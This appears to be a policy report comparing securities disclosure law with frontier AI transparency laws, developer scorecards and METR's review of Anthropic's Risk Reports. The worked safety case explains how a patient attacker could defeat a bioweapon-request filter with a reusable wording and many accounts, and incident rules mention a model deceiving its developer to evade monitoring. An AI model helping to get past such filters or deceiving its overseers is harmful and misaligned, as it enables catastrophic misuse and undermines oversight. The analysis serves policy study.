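Congress passed the 1933 Act largely because it believed that swindlers had cheated the public, yet researchers know less about past fraud than about past share prices, because a successful fraud may leave no record. Binz and Graham describe how George Benston, an accounting scholar, searched the literature in 1969 for references to financial fraud and found no evidence that it had been more common before the securities acts than after them. Joel Seligman, a historian of the SEC, criticized Benston's search in 1983,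 did his own, and found much more fraud in the earlier period. They disagree partly about what to count as fraud. Insider trading, for example, was not illegal in the early 1900s, so writers of the time would not have called it fraud.

The government punished more people. In its first four years the SEC obtained 288 permanent injunctions against 657 firms and individuals, and the Justice Department secured 403 criminal convictions. But these figures could rise either because fraud was increasing or because officials had started to look for it. Seligman also argued that in later decades most securities fraud occurred at companies that did not have to file regular reports with the SEC. That fits the idea that reporting deters fraud, but these companies were often smaller and more obscure, which would have attracted swindlers anyway.

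### Why the 1930s are hard to read

The Act took effect during the Depression. The companies that could sell stock in 1934 differed from those that had sold it in 1928, and buyers who had just lost their savings were presumably more careful with or without a new law. The long-run results of the 1920s issues also include the crash, and dividing by a market average corrects for that only if new companies suffer as much in a slump as old ones.

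Researchers would normally deal with this by comparing the affected companies with similar ones that the law left alone, but the Act covered nearly every substantial public offering in the country from the same date. The exempt securities, such as government bonds, are too different from a new industrial stock to compare with it. Studies of the 1934 Act have to use companies that the law affected less as their comparison, as Benston did in 1973 and Binz and Graham did later.

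Several reforms also arrived together. The duty to disclose came with liability under Section 11. On July 1, 1933, the New York Stock Exchange began to require audited accounts from newly listed companies. Within another year, Congress had added regular reporting and created the SEC. If Simon is right that buyers made smaller mistakes afterwards, they may have learned more from the registration statement, or the underwriter may have telephoned Calder's customers because it was afraid of a lawsuit. No study of the period has separated these effects, so evidence that the reforms worked as a package doesn't establish that publication alone would have worked.

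### Extending the rules to more companies

Congress accidentally created a better experiment. The 1934 Act had left out many companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. Some were large, and their shareholders could know little about them. More than a quarter of the companies in a sample the SEC studied in 1962 had issued no financial report that year. In 1964 Congress required over-the-counter companies above a certain size to register with the SEC, publish regular audited accounts, give shareholders proper information before votes, and report insiders' holdings and trades. Exchange-listed companies had been subject to all four requirements since the 1930s, so the new law did not affect them.

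Greenstone and colleagues collected weekly prices for 1,196 over-the-counter companies from old copies of the financial newspaper Barron's. They focused on 240 that had not been filing annual reports with the SEC and were large enough for the law to cover. Between January 1963, when the proposal was taking shape, and November 1965, by which time most had complied, these companies' shares outperformed those of similar listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 percent. Companies that already met two of the four duties gained less. Over the next 58 weeks, when investors learned nothing new about the law, there was no reliable difference from the listed companies, which makes it less likely that the earlier gains came from over-the-counter stocks doing well throughout the decade.

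Those large figures depend on a statistical adjustment for companies' size and other characteristics. Without it, the 240 companies still outperformed the listed ones, but by too little to rule out chance. Greenstone and colleagues also ran a narrower test, which relied on companies having to file at different times because their financial years ended in different months. In the ten weeks around the news of each company's first filing, its shares gained about 3.5 percent more than expected on average, with or without the adjustment.

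The gain went to people who already owned the shares when the law surprised them. Anyone who bought later paid the higher price and could expect only an ordinary return, which is another reason Stigler's test could miss a real benefit. A gain for shareholders is also not necessarily a gain for society. If managers had been paying themselves too much and disclosure made them stop, shareholders gained what managers lost. Greenstone and colleagues could not measure how much of the rise was such a transfer, but they found that the affected companies' sales and income grew faster than those of listed companies, which suggests that some of the rise came from better management.

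Battalio, Hatch and Loughran disputed this account in 2011. According to Binz and Graham, the 2011 paper found that most of the companies had already been filing financial statements with the dealers' own association. It also found no change in share prices on the days when over-the-counter companies announced that they wanted to join the New York Stock Exchange, although joining would have brought the same duties. The 1964 evidence is better than anything from 1933, but it does not settle whether disclosure worked.

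A rule adopted in 1999 extended the same duties to much smaller companies, requiring those quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small stocks, to start reporting to the SEC or leave. The companies in Bushee and Leuz's 2005 study of the rule had an average market value of roughly $9 million, according to Greenstone and colleagues, compared with about $280 million for the 240 companies in the 1964 study. A large fraction left, and companies that decided to leave saw their market value fall by between 6 and 25 percent. Among companies that stayed, share prices rose, and the shares became easier to trade and stayed that way.

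So the same rule helped some shareholders and hurt others. The companies that left may have had something to hide, or they may have been honest firms that could not afford the auditors and lawyers. Either way, their shareholders lost money. For a small company, a disclosure rule can act somewhat like a ban, even though no official has judged the company's merits.

### Did state merit review pick better investments?

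State merit review allows a fairer comparison than the 1933 Act does, because strict and lenient states existed at the same time. The same stock could be sold in New Jersey and barred in Wisconsin, while federal disclosure rules applied in both. Hilke (1987) used these differences in *Minimum Quality Versus Disclosure Regulations*, a staff report for the Federal Trade Commission, to examine whether state officials had kept out bad investments and let in good ones.

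Hilke sampled common stock issues from 1973, 1976 and 1979 and found out where each had qualified for sale. He classified the states by the wording of their statutes and by what underwriters and securities lawyers said about how officials behaved, and identified sixteen that applied merit review strictly. He then compared the issues available in those states with the whole sample, all of which had met the SEC's disclosure requirements.

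Merit review made the selection of stocks a little safer. Returns on the qualifying stocks varied about 11 percent less from year to year, a statistically significant difference. They were also 3.9 percent lower on average, which fell just short of significance. A cautious investor with only one or two stocks might have accepted that trade, but one with a diversified portfolio had less reason to, since diversification already reduces the risk from any one stock.

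Officials did not do well at telling good stocks from bad. They excluded issues that went on to beat the market nearly as often as those that fell behind it. Among the 1976 and 1979 issues, about 70 percent of the below-market stocks qualified in the average strict state. The states also rarely agreed about a particular stock, although they were supposedly looking for the same faults. Hilke thought the overall pattern was close to what random selection would have produced.

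A parallel study of mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy securities, reflected worse on the officials. Funds have to renew their permission to sell every year, so by the 1970s many had long public records. Ten states applied extensive merit rules to funds, but the rules had no significant average effect on returns or risk. The funds they kept out were mostly aggressive ones that borrowed money or bought into new technology, gold and oil. Several of these appeared in a 1987 magazine list of the 25 best long-term funds. This was partly luck, since gold and oil prices had soared, and a regulator can be right to call a fund risky even if it earns high returns. But many of these funds belonged to large, well-known companies that told investors plainly what they were doing, and there was little sign of fraud.

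Hilke's method probably understates what merit review achieved. If Calder halved its price to satisfy Wisconsin, it would normally offer the lower price everywhere, so buyers in lenient states would benefit too and the comparison would show no advantage for Wisconsin. Swindlers might never have filed offerings they knew most states would refuse, and Hilke could not count these. He also could not study issues offered in only one state, because a stock rejected there never acquired a market price. Finally, he treated a company that had not applied in a state as excluded by that state, so he may have blamed officials for choices that companies made for their own reasons.

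The study is therefore better evidence about officials' ability to forecast returns than about their ability to stop fraud. On forecasting, it supports Douglas and Bates's case against official judgments of soundness. Hilke concluded that governments should adopt minimum standards only with great caution and where disclosure could not solve the problem. He added that such standards were most likely to help when officials can judge quality from information that buyers cannot use, and when buyers all want much the same thing. Investors do not all want the same thing, because some like risk and expect to be paid for it. People differ much less in their willingness to risk death or injury from a product that someone else chose to use.

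## What must frontier AI developers publish?

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to write their own safety standards, publish them and keep to them, but it sets no minimum standard. New York has passed a very similar law, and a bill in Congress would do much the same nationally. The European Union (EU) demands more from developers, but most of what they write goes to officials rather than the public.

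California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, but New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has not yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced it with a text that follows SB 53 almost word for word in many places. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

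The AI Act is the binding law in the EU. Developers may comply with it by following a code of practice or by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties began on August 2, 2025, and that the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9925 (the FRONTIER Act), in July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one member was still pressing for a committee session on the bill in late August. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor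 by mid-September.

### Who has to comply

All three American texts use the 10^26 computing threshold, but they differ on which developers are large enough to have heavier duties. California and New York use the previous year's revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses revenue and spending on AI over three years.

A start-up that had earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill but not under either state's law. A laboratory that had spent the same amount and sold nothing would not count as large under any of the three, unless it belonged to a richer corporate group.

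The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they had written it for between 5 and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

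| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act, Section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Heavier duties start above | $500 million revenue in a year | $500 million revenue in a year | No revenue line, but small firms may report in less detail | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending in three years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
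| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, counted daily |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission | US attorney general and participating state ones |

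The penalties differ more than they seem to. For a company just over California's revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so a company that published a required report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The text of SB 53 in AGORA has no such rule. Its penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under that clause for ignoring their duties. New York's main penalty clause has the same gap.

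### What the public gets

For example, a developer with annual revenue of $700 million that is about to release a new model in California must publish a framework and a transparency report.

The framework has ten required headings. Tarn must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, what safeguards it applies to models that cross them, how it reviews those safeguards before a release, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of models it uses in-house. The statute does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough. Another heading covers outside assessors, but Tarn only has to describe how it "approaches" using them. On a literal reading, a company that used none could comply by stating that. New York's version is slightly more demanding, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

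Tarn breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, but it can change the framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one. Suppose Tarn's framework commits it to outside testing before it releases any model that crosses a threshold. The text of the law appears to allow Tarn to drop that commitment on March 1, release the model on March 2 and announce the change on March 31.

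A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. Every frontier developer has to list basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. As a large developer, Tarn must also summarize its risk assessments, outside evaluation and the other steps it took under its framework. A few sentences on each might be enough. For example, Tarn could write that the model crossed the company's first threshold for biological weapons, that the company has turned on filters, and that an outside firm tested the model for two weeks.

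The FRONTIER Act would require a similar report, in a machine-readable format. Its main addition is a yearly audit, in which an outside auditor hired by each large developer would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audit would not test whether the framework itself was adequate. For the very largest developers, the bill assigns that task to licensed verifiers.

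Developers may have to publish less in Europe than in California. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They need not publish a report on a model that is about as safe as one already assessed.

All these texts let developers redact sensitive material. In California and New York, a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to send the original to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would require it to give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. But the bill also adds "risk-prevention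 mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction, and those mechanisms are what an outside reader would most want to know about.

### What only officials see

The American transparency reports cover models that a developer makes available to others. If Tarn uses a powerful model only inside the company, perhaps to write code for the next one, the public gets no report on it. Officials get a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and Tarn may choose a different schedule if it is reasonable. In New York, and under the federal bill, officials would have to agree to a different schedule.

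New York and the FRONTIER Act also require something like registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike a registration statement under the 1933 Act, this statement is about the company, listing names, addresses, major owners and people for officials to contact. It contains nothing about what the model can do. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, and the federal penalty is $10,000 a day.

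The EU's confidential filing is much more informative. A company following the code gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this work, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The office sees the full report except for any redactions required by national security law. The report includes all the test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let an official see whether a "failed" attempt at a dangerous task was hopeless or nearly succeeded. The company also submits any available reports from outside evaluators and compares the risks with and without its safeguards.

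The code also goes further on the decision to release. Companies that follow it may proceed only if they have judged the risks acceptable under criteria they wrote and justified in advance, with a margin for error. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model. The company makes this judgment itself, and the code does not require the AI Office to agree before the release. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that the company supplies an interim version explaining why the risks are acceptable.

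Incident reports are the other main confidential filing, and the rules differ in what counts as an incident as well as in how quickly it must be reported. Suppose hackers copy the weights of Tarn's model, and Tarn finds out before anyone is harmed. Under the FRONTIER Act, Tarn would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under the EU code, it would have five days to report the theft. In California and New York it would not have to report it, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The same limit applies to loss of control over a model. Both states do require a report if, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

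The public learns about incidents slowly. The states exempt the reports from their public records laws and publish an anonymised, combined summary once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. A hospital that could have defended itself against a kind of attack may therefore hear about it only months later, without learning which model was involved. Officials can share the reports with other agencies sooner.

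SB 53 also helps officials get information from employees. Staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks may tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its response. These protections are valuable because the rest of the statute relies heavily on what developers report about themselves, which employees may be able to contradict.

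### A safety case, worked through

Tarn's transparency report gives test results, while a safety case would have to explain why they make the release safe. Suppose that Tarn's model knows enough biology to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and the report states that a filter blocked 99 percent of harmful requests in tests. With invented figures, the safety case might run as follows:

- **Claim:** With the filter on, an amateur who sets out to get this help from the model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.
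- **Argument:** The amateur would need answers to ten separate hard questions. The filter blocks 99 of every 100 such requests, and Tarn closes an account as soon as the filter blocks one. Nobody is likely to get all ten answers.
- **Evidence:** Biologists wrote 5,000 harmful requests, and the filter stopped 4,950 of them. In a separate trial, amateurs who had fewer than ten answers got no further than people using a search engine.
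- **Assumptions:** Getting one request past the filter does not make it easier to get the next one past. People cannot keep opening new accounts. Nobody has stolen the weights, since a thief could run the model without the filter.

If the first assumption is true, the chance of getting ten requests through in a row is 0.01^10, or 1 in 100 billion billion, and Tarn's claim is far too cautious. But if some wordings fool the filter every time, anyone who gets one request through can get the other nine through the same way. The chance of success for a single account is then 1 in 100, ten times what Tarn claimed. If the second assumption is also false, and the amateur opens 100 accounts and tries a new wording with each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

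The transparency report would contain the same 99 percent figure in every version of this scenario. The figure is true and relevant, but a reader could not tell from it whether the filter was nearly perfect or nearly useless against a patient attacker. Outside researchers could use the published assumptions to decide where to look for flaws. Someone experienced in defeating filters could search for a wording that gets past the filter repeatedly, and finding just one would undermine the whole argument.

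The EU's Model Report comes closest to a safety case among the documents these rules require. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For Tarn, those conditions would include the discovery of a reusable wording, and Tarn would then have to update the report. But this material goes to the AI Office, and the public summary only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act don't require the developer to provide such a justification.

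There are reasons not to publish everything. Attackers could use a list of weak assumptions, so Tarn would need to remove some details, such as examples of wordings that nearly worked. A company that has already decided to release a model can also write a persuasive case for doing so. Publishing the case would make its mistakes easier to find, but someone would still have to look for them.

### Compared with the 1933 Act

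| | Securities Act of 1933 | California and New York | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act, Section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 20 days on paper, often longer | None | None | None |
| Official check for completeness | Staff review before the sale; stop orders | None before release | AI Office can ask for more, but need not clear the release | None before release |
| Prescribed metrics | Financial accounts in a set form | None; developers choose tests and thresholds | None; developers choose, but must use state-of-the-art methods | None in the bill; officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks |
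| Liability for false statements | Issuer liable even if honest and careful | Materially false or misleading statements, unless in good faith and reasonable | Fines for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests | Knowing falsehoods in the release report, with the same exception |
| Private lawsuits | Buyers can sue | No right to sue over false or missing disclosures | None in the code | None in Section 4 |
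| Gatekeepers | Auditors and underwriters, liable to buyers | None required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly outside auditor |

The SEC's staff can question Calder's filing while Calder waits to sell its shares, but Tarn has no waiting period and can publish its report at the moment it releases the model. If Tarn also released the weights, thousands of people might have copies before the first outside expert had finished reading the report.

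The lack of common metrics makes comparison harder. An analyst can compare Calder's profits with another company's because both follow the same accounting rules. If two AI developers each report that their filters block 99 percent of harmful requests, one may have tested its filters on far easier requests than the other. The FRONTIER Act's rules on frameworks could make such reports easier to compare, depending on what officials put in them.

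The rules on false statements treat an honest mistake differently. Suppose that Tarn honestly reports 99 percent, but its testers accidentally reused requests from the filter's training, and the true figure is 90 percent. If the 1933 Act's rule applied, Tarn would be liable for a material falsehood however honest and careful it had been. Under SB 53, the statement must have been reasonable as well as made in good faith, and Tarn might struggle to show that it was reasonable if nobody had checked the test. Under the FRONTIER Act, Tarn would not have violated the rule on false statements, because it did not know that the figure was wrong. The bill also has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it would rarely matter, because a developer that knowingly gives a false figure is seldom acting in good faith. The bill is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it covers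 deliberate falsehoods about minor matters as well as important ones.

Penalties under the American texts go to the government. If Calder misleads its buyers, they can recover their losses, but a hospital harmed by a false statement about Tarn's model gets nothing under SB 53. The hospital may still have a claim under ordinary law, such as negligence, which both states leave in place, and Tarn's published promises might help it show what the company knew. Neither state counts a fall in share prices as property damage when defining catastrophic risk, and Tarn's investors have to rely on securities law.

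The FRONTIER Act's auditor looks most like a 1933 gatekeeper, but Douglas expected gatekeepers to be careful because they feared lawsuits from buyers. Section 4 gives people harmed by a model no claim against the auditor who certified the developer's compliance. The independence rules remove one reason for the auditor to be lenient but add little reason to be thorough.

### Why supporters favour these rules

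In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature said that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that some were not reporting consistently or fully enough, so the state needed to make the practice mandatory. This argument is sensible because, while publication is voluntary, a company can gain an advantage by quietly dropping expensive safeguards that its rivals have kept. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its safeguards, but it has to announce that it has done so.

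The legislature also wanted timely warnings for the government and did not want to burden smaller companies. It acknowledged in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and it did not present transparency as sufficient. Governor Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York has largely followed it. Obernolte argues for federal rules on the grounds that developers should not have to deal with a patchwork of state ones. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he promised oversight that would focus on the largest developers without undermining American innovation.

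Anthropic gave a different reason in a transparency proposal of July 2025, when it still favoured disclosure over approval. It argued that methods for testing models were changing so quickly that a detailed government standard could soon be out of date. It therefore proposed that the largest developers publish their own safety frameworks and system cards, and that lying about compliance be illegal. The EU code, which has stricter rules, also says that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The pace of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute. It is a weaker reason to allow a release before anyone outside the company has read the results, since experts can question a test without an official standard to compare it with.

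Disclosure had support from people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to become. In October 2024, Dean Ball, a policy researcher generally sceptical of AI regulation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over doubts about how responsibly it would behave, argued in a joint article in Time that the public needed better information either way. Better information would give people more warning if Kokotajlo's fears were right, and would help to show it if they were exaggerated.

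Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to disclose important new abilities as soon as they observed them, even in unreleased models, and to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They also wanted developers to publish safety cases, and they asked for whistleblower protections. California has since protected some whistleblowers and required confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but it does not require developers to publish safety cases.

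## Can outsiders trust what developers publish?

California and New York leave developers to describe their own tests, thresholds and safeguards. Leading developers did this voluntarily for several years before any law required it, so they already have a track record. Some published their documents late or not at all, and the most open companies disclose far more than the rest. Even Anthropic, which is rated highest for sharing information, gave the public a more reassuring account of one risk in August 2026 than it had written privately.

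### What the scorecards measure

A Stanford-led team of academics has graded AI companies' openness since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company out of 100, with one point for each item it discloses about itself and its main model, on matters such as training data, computing power, risks and effects on users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40 across 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. Part of that drop may come from new items and newly added companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek.

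IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, neither xAI nor Midjourney shares any information about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. Seven of the companies submitted reports on their own models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the researchers had to compile the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

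The questions range well beyond safety, so IBM's lead is weak evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also has a more useful result: companies that sell mainly to other businesses are considerably more open. One possible reason is that corporate customers can ask questions before they sign a contract. People who never use a model but might be injured by it don't have that opportunity.

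The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses safety more directly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, partly by surveying the companies. A panel of independent experts then grades each company on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The last column below covers how well each company has prepared for AI that could match or surpass people.

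| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

All nine companies scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety. A company can openly admit that it has no good plan, and a pure disclosure law requires nothing more. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has the strictest rules. However, the index came out a month before the European Commission could enforce them.

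The grades in the 2026 AI Safety Index are a panel's opinions and depend on what the companies chose to reveal. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

### Late, missing and disputed documents

Voluntary disclosures came late or not at all several times in 2025. Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published the model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card only in August.

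SB 53 now requires a transparency report by the time a frontier model is released, but Google's and OpenAI's explanations might still hold in some cases. The statute does not count giving outsiders a model as a release if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it. It also covers only models above the computing threshold, and Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about computing power. Outsiders usually have no way to check a developer's claim that a new model falls below the threshold.

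The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it said it had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI had released the model without them, which the group said broke the law. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law. Because developers write their own frameworks, vague wording leaves them room to argue later about what they promised.

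California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. That could mean that developers have complied or that nobody outside has been able to prove a violation. The state's first annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are not due until January 2027.

### A commitment that Anthropic withdrew

A developer can rewrite its own framework if it finds the framework inconvenient. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to a unilateral pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new version promised a delay only if, broadly, Anthropic was leading the field and thought the risk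 of catastrophe was significant.

No disclosure law prevented the change. SB 53 may not have applied to it, because Anthropic keeps its California framework as a separate document. If the law had applied, Anthropic would have met the 30-day deadline, because it published the new text and its reasons immediately.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the safety index's reviewers found that three other developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or eliminated commitments to pause.

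Anthropic's new policy added regular public Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, and the company sometimes invites outsiders to review the reports. Those reviews are the best evidence yet of how much readers can rely on what a developer says about itself.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The main reviewer has been Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic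 to revise the public report.

In its second Risk Report, a 186-page document published in August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company had not noticed the gap at the time, and it raised its rating of the related chemical and biological risk. Any safety document from those months that relied on the classifier would presumably have been wrong, even if it was written honestly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the report because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

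The same report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim, reporting that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by writing "roughly two" than "less than two".

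The difference between 1.97 and 2 would hardly matter if Anthropic had not made two the trigger in its own policy. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the company has to treat progress as dramatically accelerated in these circumstances:

- It observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
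- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

A reader of the August report would have concluded that Anthropic was still short of its early warning threshold, while its staff privately thought it might already have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. On November 10, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

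METR published the review on November 5 alongside a much larger study of its own. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a passage in which METR says Anthropic also gave them forecasts for a future model and measurements from several stages of training.

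METR's access was limited, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received permission to use them. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is a score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before.

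That figure is less certain than its 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, because the interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Different ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

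METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Readers cannot check that guess because Anthropic had the reasons for it removed, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR reported that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a real concern for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

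On November 27, a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

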